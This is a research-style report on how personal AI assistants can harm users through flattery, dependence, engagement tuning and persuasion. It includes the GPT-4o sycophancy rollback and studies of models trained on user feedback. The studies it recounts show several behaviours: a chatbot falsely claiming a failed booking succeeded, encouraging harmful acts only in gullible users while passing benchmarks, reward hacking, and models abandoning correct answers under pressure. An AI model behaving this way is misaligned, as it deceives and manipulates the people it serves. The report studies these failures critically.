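# Flattery, Dependence, Attention and Persuasion: Harms from Personal AI Assistants if Capabilities Plateau

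## What is a pocket assistant, and what would a capability plateau leave unchanged?

A pocket assistant is a general-purpose AI assistant that runs on a person's phone or wearable device, answers at any time and adapts to that person. Several came out in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse on September 8, Apple shipped a rebuilt Siri on September 14, and OpenAI launched Dots on September 29.

People bring such assistants their work, their health and their love lives, and an assistant can serve them badly without getting a single fact wrong. It may flatter them by agreeing with or validating them more than the facts or their interests warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. It may encourage emotional reliance, where a person turns to it for comfort in a way that is hard to give up or that crowds out other people. Its maker may tune it to hold attention (engagement optimization), or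 it may nudge its user's opinions without the user noticing. These are alignment failures, meaning that a system reliably pursues something other than what serves its user or its stated purpose. Much writing on alignment is about far more capable future systems, but we can also ask which of these failures would still matter if models never got any better.

### A day with the assistant

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. They collected video diaries in the spring of 2025, then met people in their homes and offices for about two hours each. The day described below is a rough composite of some of their lives, with the products of late 2026 added.

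A day with a pocket assistant can start before the user asks for anything, with the assistant going through the inbox overnight. When the journalist Casey Newton tested Dots, it turned down a radio request that clashed with Newton's schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). At breakfast, the user might need help fixing a broken door. Liam, one of the Americans in the ethnography (all the names are pseudonyms), did not know the name of the part he needed, so he sent ChatGPT a photograph and it identified the part. At work, the user might need help with emails. Charmaine, in Singapore, had a chatbot draft hers and prepare her for meetings, and she credited it with her raise. At lunch, a parent might use the assistant to read up on autism services, as Koh did, to judge whether a son's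 clinicians are any good.

In the afternoon the assistant orders groceries or phones customer service, and sends a reminder about an exercise plan. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) lists the first two jobs for Muse. By evening the user is talking to it about personal matters. Angela, who was juggling several jobs and had recently lost a parent, would open a conversation with "Let's talk about this guy, or my grief", or bring up her diet or trouble at work. She called the chatbot her advisor and her "big sister".

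A user's last conversation of the night with an assistant may involve no task. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, was sad to be venting to a machine "because it feels like I have no one else".

Many people use their assistants only for practical tasks. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends nearby, had his chatbot proofread emails and help with the curriculum, and he rejected the idea that anyone might form an emotional bond with it.

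### The parts

A pocket assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and that writes its answers a small piece at a time. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, so companies have people score or compare the model's answers, then train it further to give the kind of answers that scored well. Engineers call the score the reward signal. It records what people liked, which may differ from what was good for them.

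The company also starts each conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user normally does not see. It might set a tone, forbid a topic or give the assistant a name. The company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

Memory works in much the same way. Separate software stores notes about the user and inserts the relevant ones into the text that the model reads before it answers. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes a template with a slot for these notes. The template tells the model to act as an expert communicator and use the notes to make its response "personalized and engaging". Everyone uses the same model, but with different notes. The notes also affect the model's manner, since answers in that test became more deferential when memory was turned on.

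Unlike older chatbots, which only replied to users, a pocket assistant can send proactive messages to start a conversation, either on a schedule or when something happens. OpenAI promotes this feature on its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), which describes the product at its best as delivering finished work before the user has thought to ask. On companion apps, where chatbots are sold as friends or partners, proactive messages can make the chatbot seem more human. One user in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) recalled that they turned the companion from something like a tool into something "more like a person in my eyes".

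The newest products are also agents, which means they act as well as talk. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user.

### How many people, on what devices

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025, according to OpenAI's keynote figures in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). It had 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and OpenAI announced in August that it had passed a billion active users. By September 29, OpenAI was referring to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year before, according to quarterly results from Google's parent, Alphabet, reported in *Gemini app gains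 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

These two figures are hard to compare because one counts monthly users and the other weekly users. Someone who opens an app only on the first of each month is a monthly user but appears in only about one weekly count in four. Many people surely use both products. Neither figure measures how long people stay or what they talk about, though *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support.

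Most of these people are also not using a pocket assistant in the full sense. Muse opened only to adults in the United States. Dots was at first limited to subscribers to ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan, and reached the cheaper Plus plan on December 2 (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). A huge number of people already use chatbots habitually, but always-on assistants that act for their users are just starting to spread among them.

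Pocket assistants reach people mostly through their phones. Apple released the new Siri on September 14 with iOS 27, its iPhone software (Pandey, 2026, *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you’ll actually notice*). Siri now has its own app with a history of conversations, and it draws on an index of the user's data, including messages, calendar and whatever is on the screen (Brome, 2026, *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI*). Users can also point the camera at something and ask Siri about it. They can message Muse in WhatsApp, and a Dot answers text messages and voice calls. Meta lists four lines of AI glasses in the menu above *Introducing Muse* (2026). OpenAI had no device on sale at the end of September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the hardware was "worth waiting for" (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*).

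### The supposition

In a capability plateau, from some date onward, no new model can do anything that the best existing models cannot. It reasons no better, plans no further ahead and, given the same facts about a person, argues no more persuasively. Only model capability stops improving. The number of users and the hours they spend can keep rising. Assistants keep longer memories and gain access to more of their users' data. Companies continue to tune their models on user behaviour by recording which answers bring people back and adjusting the model to give more of them. This tuning changes a model's default behaviour without adding to its capabilities.

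The plateau is hypothetical, since capabilities were rising fast in late 2026. Rijo reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called the company's strongest frontier model, fifteen days after releasing Gemini 4 Argon.

Efficiency and capability tend to improve together, but under the plateau the price of running a given model may keep falling. OpenAI told Ortiz that efficiency gains let it open Dots to more subscribers. Many people do not have the best model now, so the assistant in an ordinary person's pocket could still improve a good deal. Free Gemini accounts, for example, have had only Flash-Lite since October 9, having lost access to two other models.

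Companies would probably keep offering pocket assistants even with no better model to sell, because they can make money from them in other ways. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reported that Meta's chief executive expects the company's agent to earn more per user than its apps do and plans to fund it with a cut of transactions. OpenAI, in a post from earlier in the year, put its advertising pilot at more than $100 million in annualized revenue after less than six weeks. Transaction revenue depends on people buying things and advertising revenue on people continuing to use the product, so neither requires a smarter model. One person interviewed for *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support from general-purpose AI, thought that maximum use of a technology often runs against people's well-being.

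Access to data can grow just as quietly. A new Dot can access only its own cloud computer, and it asks for permission whenever a task needs more. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found the requests well paced, grew comfortable with letting the Dot do more, and within days was using it "more and more". Asking this way is considerate, but it is also how an assistant gains access to a great deal of someone's personal data without any change in the underlying model.

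The ethnography by Beacock and colleagues suggests that a plateau would not drive many users away, even if the mistakes were never fixed. Rhonda, who owns a small business, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot. She valued feeling more capable, and the researchers found the same pattern in many other participants. They caution that people may feel more capable without gaining new skills or material benefits. The evidence is also limited because they recruited daily chatbot users, which left out anyone who had quit after a failure like Rhonda's.

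### Three tests

Arguments about AI takeover, in which systems seize control from people who are trying to keep it, usually assume systems that plan and act far better than current ones. Assuming a plateau therefore excludes takeover from this report, but the assumption is not evidence that takeover is unlikely. The report covers failures that require no new capabilities, and a failure must pass three tests to be included.

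The harm has to occur with existing models. Heavy use is easy to mistake for harm, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with an AI model, has sensible rules for avoiding this mistake. A conversation of a hundred messages does not by itself count as dependency, and neither does consulting the assistant about every part of life or calling it a friend. There must be some sign that the person is functioning less well or has lost other sources of support.

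The harm has to be able to grow without better models, through more users, longer memories, wider access or more intensive tuning. A blunder that comes from weak reasoning might persist under a plateau, but nothing would make it worse. Flattery that wins high ratings could get worse, because further tuning for ratings would reinforce it.

The effect also has to persist under realistic conditions of use. Paid volunteers in an experiment read what they are given and answer questions straight afterwards, while people at home skim, get interrupted, ask a friend or close the app. An effect measured in an experiment may therefore disappear at home. It may also grow, because people can use an assistant for much longer than any laboratory study lasts.

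### Reading the numbers

Applying the tests means reading experiments, and four terms come up constantly.

A correlation is a tendency of two things to go together. Suppose that among 200 users, those who chat for two hours a day are lonelier than those who chat for ten minutes. The chatting may isolate them, or lonely people may chat more. Something else may also cause both, as it might for Angela, who has lost a parent and whose friends and family are distant.

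A randomized trial can separate these. Flip a coin for each of the 200, switch proactive messages on for heads and off for tails, and wait a month. Chance alone sorted the people, so the two groups started out much alike in loneliness, age and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If they end the month further apart than luck would explain, the messages did it. (For that month, at least, and for people like those 200.)

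Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Rijo cites an estimate from the measurement firm Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June. A headline could report this as a rise of 13 percentage points or a rise of 76%, because 13 is 76% of 17.

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. If loneliness scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a chatbot that lowers the average by 4 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of the same size would be 0.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the group past about 8 in every 100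 of the others, which is modest. But this is an average, so a 4-point drop could mean that everyone's score fell by 4, or that one person in ten dropped by 40 and nobody else changed.

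## Why does training on users' approval go wrong?

People who compare an assistant's answers slightly prefer the more agreeable ones. Training on those preferences can make the assistant flatter users consistently, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

### From ratings to a reward model

The company first collects many thousands of comparisons on all sorts of subjects. In each one, a model writes two answers to the same message, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Suppose the message describes a plan to open a café. Answer A calls the plan brilliant, while answer B praises the menu and points out that the rent would use up the profits.

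No company can hire people to judge every answer its model will ever give, so engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a message and an answer and puts out a single number, r, which serves as the reward signal. Engineers commonly fit these numbers with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

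The left-hand side is the chance that a rater chooses A, and exp is the exponential function. This chance depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, raters split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, about 73% of raters choose A, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% do. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' choices. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60 to 40, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.405.

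That number doesn't show why the raters chose as they did. Some may have found answer A kinder, some may have shared the user's optimism about cafés, and some may have skimmed.

Engineers then tune the assistant itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so engineers also penalize it for departing from its original behaviour. The weight of that penalty is β (beta). The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form:

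tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The tuned assistant's probability of giving each answer is the original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a light penalty, which lets the reward change the assistant more. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

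### How 60 to 40 becomes 87 to 13

Suppose that before tuning, the assistant flattered 10% of the people who brought it a plan, which is odds of 1 to 9. Raters prefer the flattering answer 60 to 40, so the reward gap is 0.405. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The new odds are 58 to 9, so the assistant now flatters about 87% of these people.

An assistant that merely copied its raters' preferences would flatter 60% of the time. Tuning overshoots because it searches for higher scores, and flattery scores a little higher every time. How far it overshoots depends on β. In the same example, a β of 1 takes flattery from 10% to only 14%, a β of 0.2 takes it to 46%, and a β of 0.05 takes it past 99%. The starting point matters as well. An assistant that began by flattering one person in a thousand would reach only 5% or 6% at a β of 0.1. (All this is simplified,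 since it gives every flattering answer one score and every candid answer another.)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. When a user holds a false belief, tuning makes the assistant agree more often exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the correcting ones. To test publicly available reward models, they took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the right answer, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

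On the remaining questions the rewards favoured correction, and there the same pressure made the model more truthful. In the test, several answers were drawn for each question and the one with the highest reward was kept. As the number drawn increased, agreement with the user's mistake rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Training on ratings therefore exaggerates whatever the reward already favours on a given kind of question, which need not be flattery.

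A 60 to 40 lean toward the more agreeable answer is close to what was found in two of three large collections of human preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded the answers in each collection by how far they agreed with the user. Leaving ties aside, the more agreeable answer won about 59 to 41 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, rated by crowdworkers, and by the same margin on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote. It won only 52 to 48 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. In the worked example, 59 to 41 would raise flattery from 10% to about 80%, and 52 to 48 would raise it to roughly 20%.

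Those figures overstate the problem. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and when the more agreeable answer won, the user was often right. The worrying cases are those where the user was wrong. When users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won, by 2.3 points. Even agreeing with users who are right can do some harm, since a reward model may learn from it to favor agreement whether or not the user is right.

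Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, because any misconception in the message then affects the rating too. Chatbot Arena's large margin fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own questions, but the collections also differ in other ways. Users who press a thumbs-up button inside a chatbot are also rating answers to their own questions.

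### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On April 28 it began restoring the older version, which took about a day.

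The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in the weights given to different rewards can make an assistant flatter users more. OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward and the flattering answer scores 0.4 higher on the thumbs reward. If only the primary reward counts, then with β at 0.1, an assistant that flattered 10% of the time drops to about 1.5%. If each reward gets half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and flattery rises to about 23%, even though the primary reward still favours the candid answer by 0.2.

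Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users try the new model while others keep the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and decided to release the update. It later called that decision wrong.

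Willison (2025), in a post that borrowed OpenAI's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B tests were also a poor check for sycophancy, because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kinds of approval that the new signal rewarded. A model that had become too good at winning approval would therefore do well on them.

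OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. A shorter account from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Commercial pressure may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, says that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success.

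### Simulated users, then real ones

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this kind of training could go much further. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. The simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings, then repeated the process.

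Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four test settings. In one, users confided an urge to take drugs or steal and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed in a way the user could not see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In the other two, it learned to play down the risks when users were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking, and to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

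The researchers then made the confiding setting more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. These users had background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and advise everyone else properly, because this earned the highest reward and the background descriptions let it tell the two groups apart.

Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect this behaviour. The trained models scored about the same as the original, and the difference vanished when only 2% of users were susceptible. Safeguards during training helped only in part. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began discouraging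 people from travelling instead. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The users in the experiment were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptible ones themselves. They conceded that their simulated feedback does not represent real feedback in every setting, and that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. They showed that a modest model and a simple training method can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but they did not measure how many real users do.

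Researchers at Meta have since trained models on the reactions of real users, with milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to a message from Meta's assistant. They then tuned three versions of the assistant with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart reward no weight, a little weight or more weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

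The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, a rise from about 10 to about 13 in every 10,000 messages. Its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on expert raters' choices, fell by 16%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people often leave a heart as they sign off. In one conversation it answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

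A later Meta team decided against training its social chatbots directly on thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. The team's other reasons included the failure of its twelfth version. A reward model built from user traffic rated that version better than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that it has tuned too hard.

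That safeguard works when too much tuning hurts the company's own figures. Test users liked the GPT-4o update, so such a check might not have stopped it. It is also unclear from these studies whether a deployed assistant would single out susceptible people. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation and did not compare more and less susceptible users.

### If people like it, what has failed?

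Training on users' approval may not go wrong at all. Adults choose their own friends, newspapers and advisers without having to prove that the choices are good for them. Someone who wants encouragement after a bad day may know that it isn't a critique. A company that withholds it substitutes its own taste for the user's, though it knows much less about the user's life. Even the raters it hires are a doubtful authority. They follow the company's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that the raters' judgments may not match what everyday users care about.

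Tuning for what people enjoy can also fix real faults. Over the fifteen versions that Nie and colleagues describe, needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of preachy answers in the team's evaluations fell from about 25% to under 18%. People's tastes also differ. Even as it withdrew the flattering update, OpenAI argued that no single default could suit 500 million people and that users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

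GPT-4o's later history gives this argument some force. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good on February 13, 2026, it acknowledged that some of these subscribers preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some of those who remained were determined enough to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). If these people know what they want and harm nobody else, it is hard to see what right a company or a regulator has to refuse them.

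Companies also make a version of this argument. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

These are good reasons to let people choose a warm or effusive assistant, but weaker reasons to train on approval. Someone who selects a cheerful personality changes only their own assistant and can change it back, whereas a thumbs-up after a pleasant chat helps shape the default for everybody, probably without the user thinking of it as a choice. Users' ratings helped produce the April 2025 update in this way, although no user had asked for it.

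A rating also records only what someone thinks at the time. The simulated travellers who gave good ratings for "your flight is booked" would have thought differently at the airport. Counting that later opinion isn't paternalistic, because it is still the traveller's own. *RLHS* (2025) tried to collect it in advance by showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before they rated it. Across three consultancy tasks and experiments with people, this served users much better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The method works best where consequences are easy to simulate, as with a purchase, and the paper expects more difficulty with long chains of cause and effect. The gap between immediate and later judgment also matters outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their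 beliefs or actions. Early ratings can also overstate how long an assistant's appeal will last.

### Preferences that change

A user's later judgment can also be a poor guide, because the assistant may have helped to form it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some. It is already hard to say which request the assistant should obey. If its makers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health because that works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice would end up eating badly and sincerely content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

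In a second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so if the system plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy is to convert him. Bob's ratings are honest throughout, and a survey of his satisfaction at the end would not reveal a problem.

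Always judging by the person's original wishes can also go wrong. If Bob had been a believer when the system first learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so a system that followed his ambition would push him into years of misery. Judging only by the person's final view is worse, because the system is then free to shape that view. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or air of authority may already have influenced them. Looking only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the first theory brings a net loss in reward, but such a system would still serve clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and erodes trust later.

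The researchers compare eight such standards and find that each one either permits influence that people would plausibly object to or forbids so much that the assistant becomes useless. Their examples are deliberately small and assume the system knows exactly how a person's preferences will change. This makes the result more troubling, because even perfect knowledge of everyone's past and future preferences would not determine which ones should count.

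### Manipulation and welcome influence

People often ask an assistant to change them, for example by teaching them Spanish, talking them out of a bad purchase or getting them to the gym, so the problem can't be influence itself. One of the eight standards tries to define acceptable influence. It allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after any change, would be at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. Spanish lessons probably meet this standard, but converting Bob does not, because the original Bob objects.

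Influence that passes this test is very likely welcome, but the test also rejects plenty of welcome influence. For example, someone who asked for help to quit smoking may, on a bad evening, wish that the assistant had never existed. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many situations the only policy that passes is to do nothing. They also point out that changing the content of Bob's story, but none of the numbers, could make the same influence look desirable. The numbers measure how satisfied each version of Bob is, but not how the system changed his mind.

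The means matter more than the size of the change. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding something relevant or exploiting a weakness, in a way the person would reject if they understood it beforehand. Welcome influence works through reasons the person can examine or methods they knowingly accepted. A gym reminder that the user asked for is welcome even if it is irritating. The false booking is manipulation because it works only as long as the traveller doesn't know the truth. The encouragement that Williams and colleagues' model gave only to its most gullible users is also manipulation. The definitions include the words "beforehand" and "knowingly" because Bob, once converted, would approve of almost anything that had converted him.

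This definition does not require the system or its makers to intend harm. Training keeps whatever methods raise the score, including hiding a failed booking if that raises it. Under this definition, a person who knows that an assistant flatters and chooses it for that reason is not being manipulated merely because the flattery is pleasant.

The case of GPT-4o's most loyal users is harder to judge. By February 2026 they could easily have read about the model's flattery, and they still wanted it, which is a good reason to respect their choice. But some had grown attached to the model over many months of conversation, and those conversations may have partly created the preference they were defending.

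## What does flattery from an assistant do to people's judgment?

Flattery from an assistant can worsen people's judgment about the facts or about themselves, even when they enjoy it. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the capital of France, is told Paris, and replies that they are fairly sure it's Nice. If the assistant apologizes and agrees, it is showing factual sycophancy, which means giving way on a claim that anyone could check. Social sycophancy, which is unearned approval of the person or their conduct, is harder to spot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship apart from money.

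An assistant can even flatter people by contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user's statement but approves of the user.

A model can also know the right answer and give it up under pressure. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, a set of factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers. With no special instructions, the model was right 59.6% of the time under these challenges. A system prompt that told it to put accuracy above agreement raised the figure to 81.9%, and one that told it to put agreement first cut it to 8.7%. A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the model was the same each time. Challenges that cite a source may be especially persuasive. Iyer (2025), in *What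 Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a test of older models on mathematics and medicine in which such challenges were the most likely to make a model adopt a wrong answer.

### How often do assistants take the user's side?

No reference book can settle whether someone behaved well, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared models with people. They sent thousands of messages to 11 models and calculated how often each one endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

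endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

This leaves out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of 3,027 requests for general advice.

Those requests came with replies from Reddit users or professional advice columnists, who endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it about 87% of the time on average, more than twice the human rate and 48 percentage points above it. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster, so the human rate was zero, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these two gaps, 48 and 51 percentage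 points.

The last set contained 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed the action in 47% of replies, again excluding those that took no side. There was no human rate for comparison, but 47% seems too high whatever that rate would be.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. According to a preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to side either with or against each post's author. A model choosing at random would have sided with about half of the authors, so 51% does not by itself show a bias toward the user. Showing one would also require testing the models on posts where readers had sided with the author. The researchers checked the forum's verdicts against those of paid crowdworkers and got similar results, but this doesn't supply the missing comparison.

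The general advice comparison avoids that weakness but has another. Columnists and popular commenters write for an audience, which may reward bluntness, and nobody established which of the actions deserved approval. Some of the 48-point gap could therefore come from the humans being too harsh, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, and newer ones are still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 requests for advice to each of 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each request described a decision, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and mentioned which way the user was leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024,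 and making models reason longer before answering changed it little. If greater capability reduced sycophancy, it should have declined over two years of better models.

These requests mostly concerned money, forecasts and policy, so they may not show how the same models handle a quarrel. Individual models can also improve. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though overly discouraging "wet blanket" replies became slightly more common. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of contested questions, but 54.8% of the time when told to be objective.

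### Quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested how this approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either defended or criticized their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

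Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize, make things better or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference between the flattered and criticized groups' ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
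| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does. Flattery still raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair things by about 10%. The flattering chatbot may have worked partly because it urged users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

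Two obvious remedies, a neutral tone and an AI label, failed. In the first experiment, half the participants read warm, chatty replies and half read neutral ones, but the tone made no significant difference to either judgment. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, yet the flattery influenced them just as much. Readers who know that advice came from an AI also need to know that it is biased in their favour. Many apparently didn't notice the bias, since Stanford reports that participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective.

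People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source somewhat more, and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

### Was it the flattery or the criticism?

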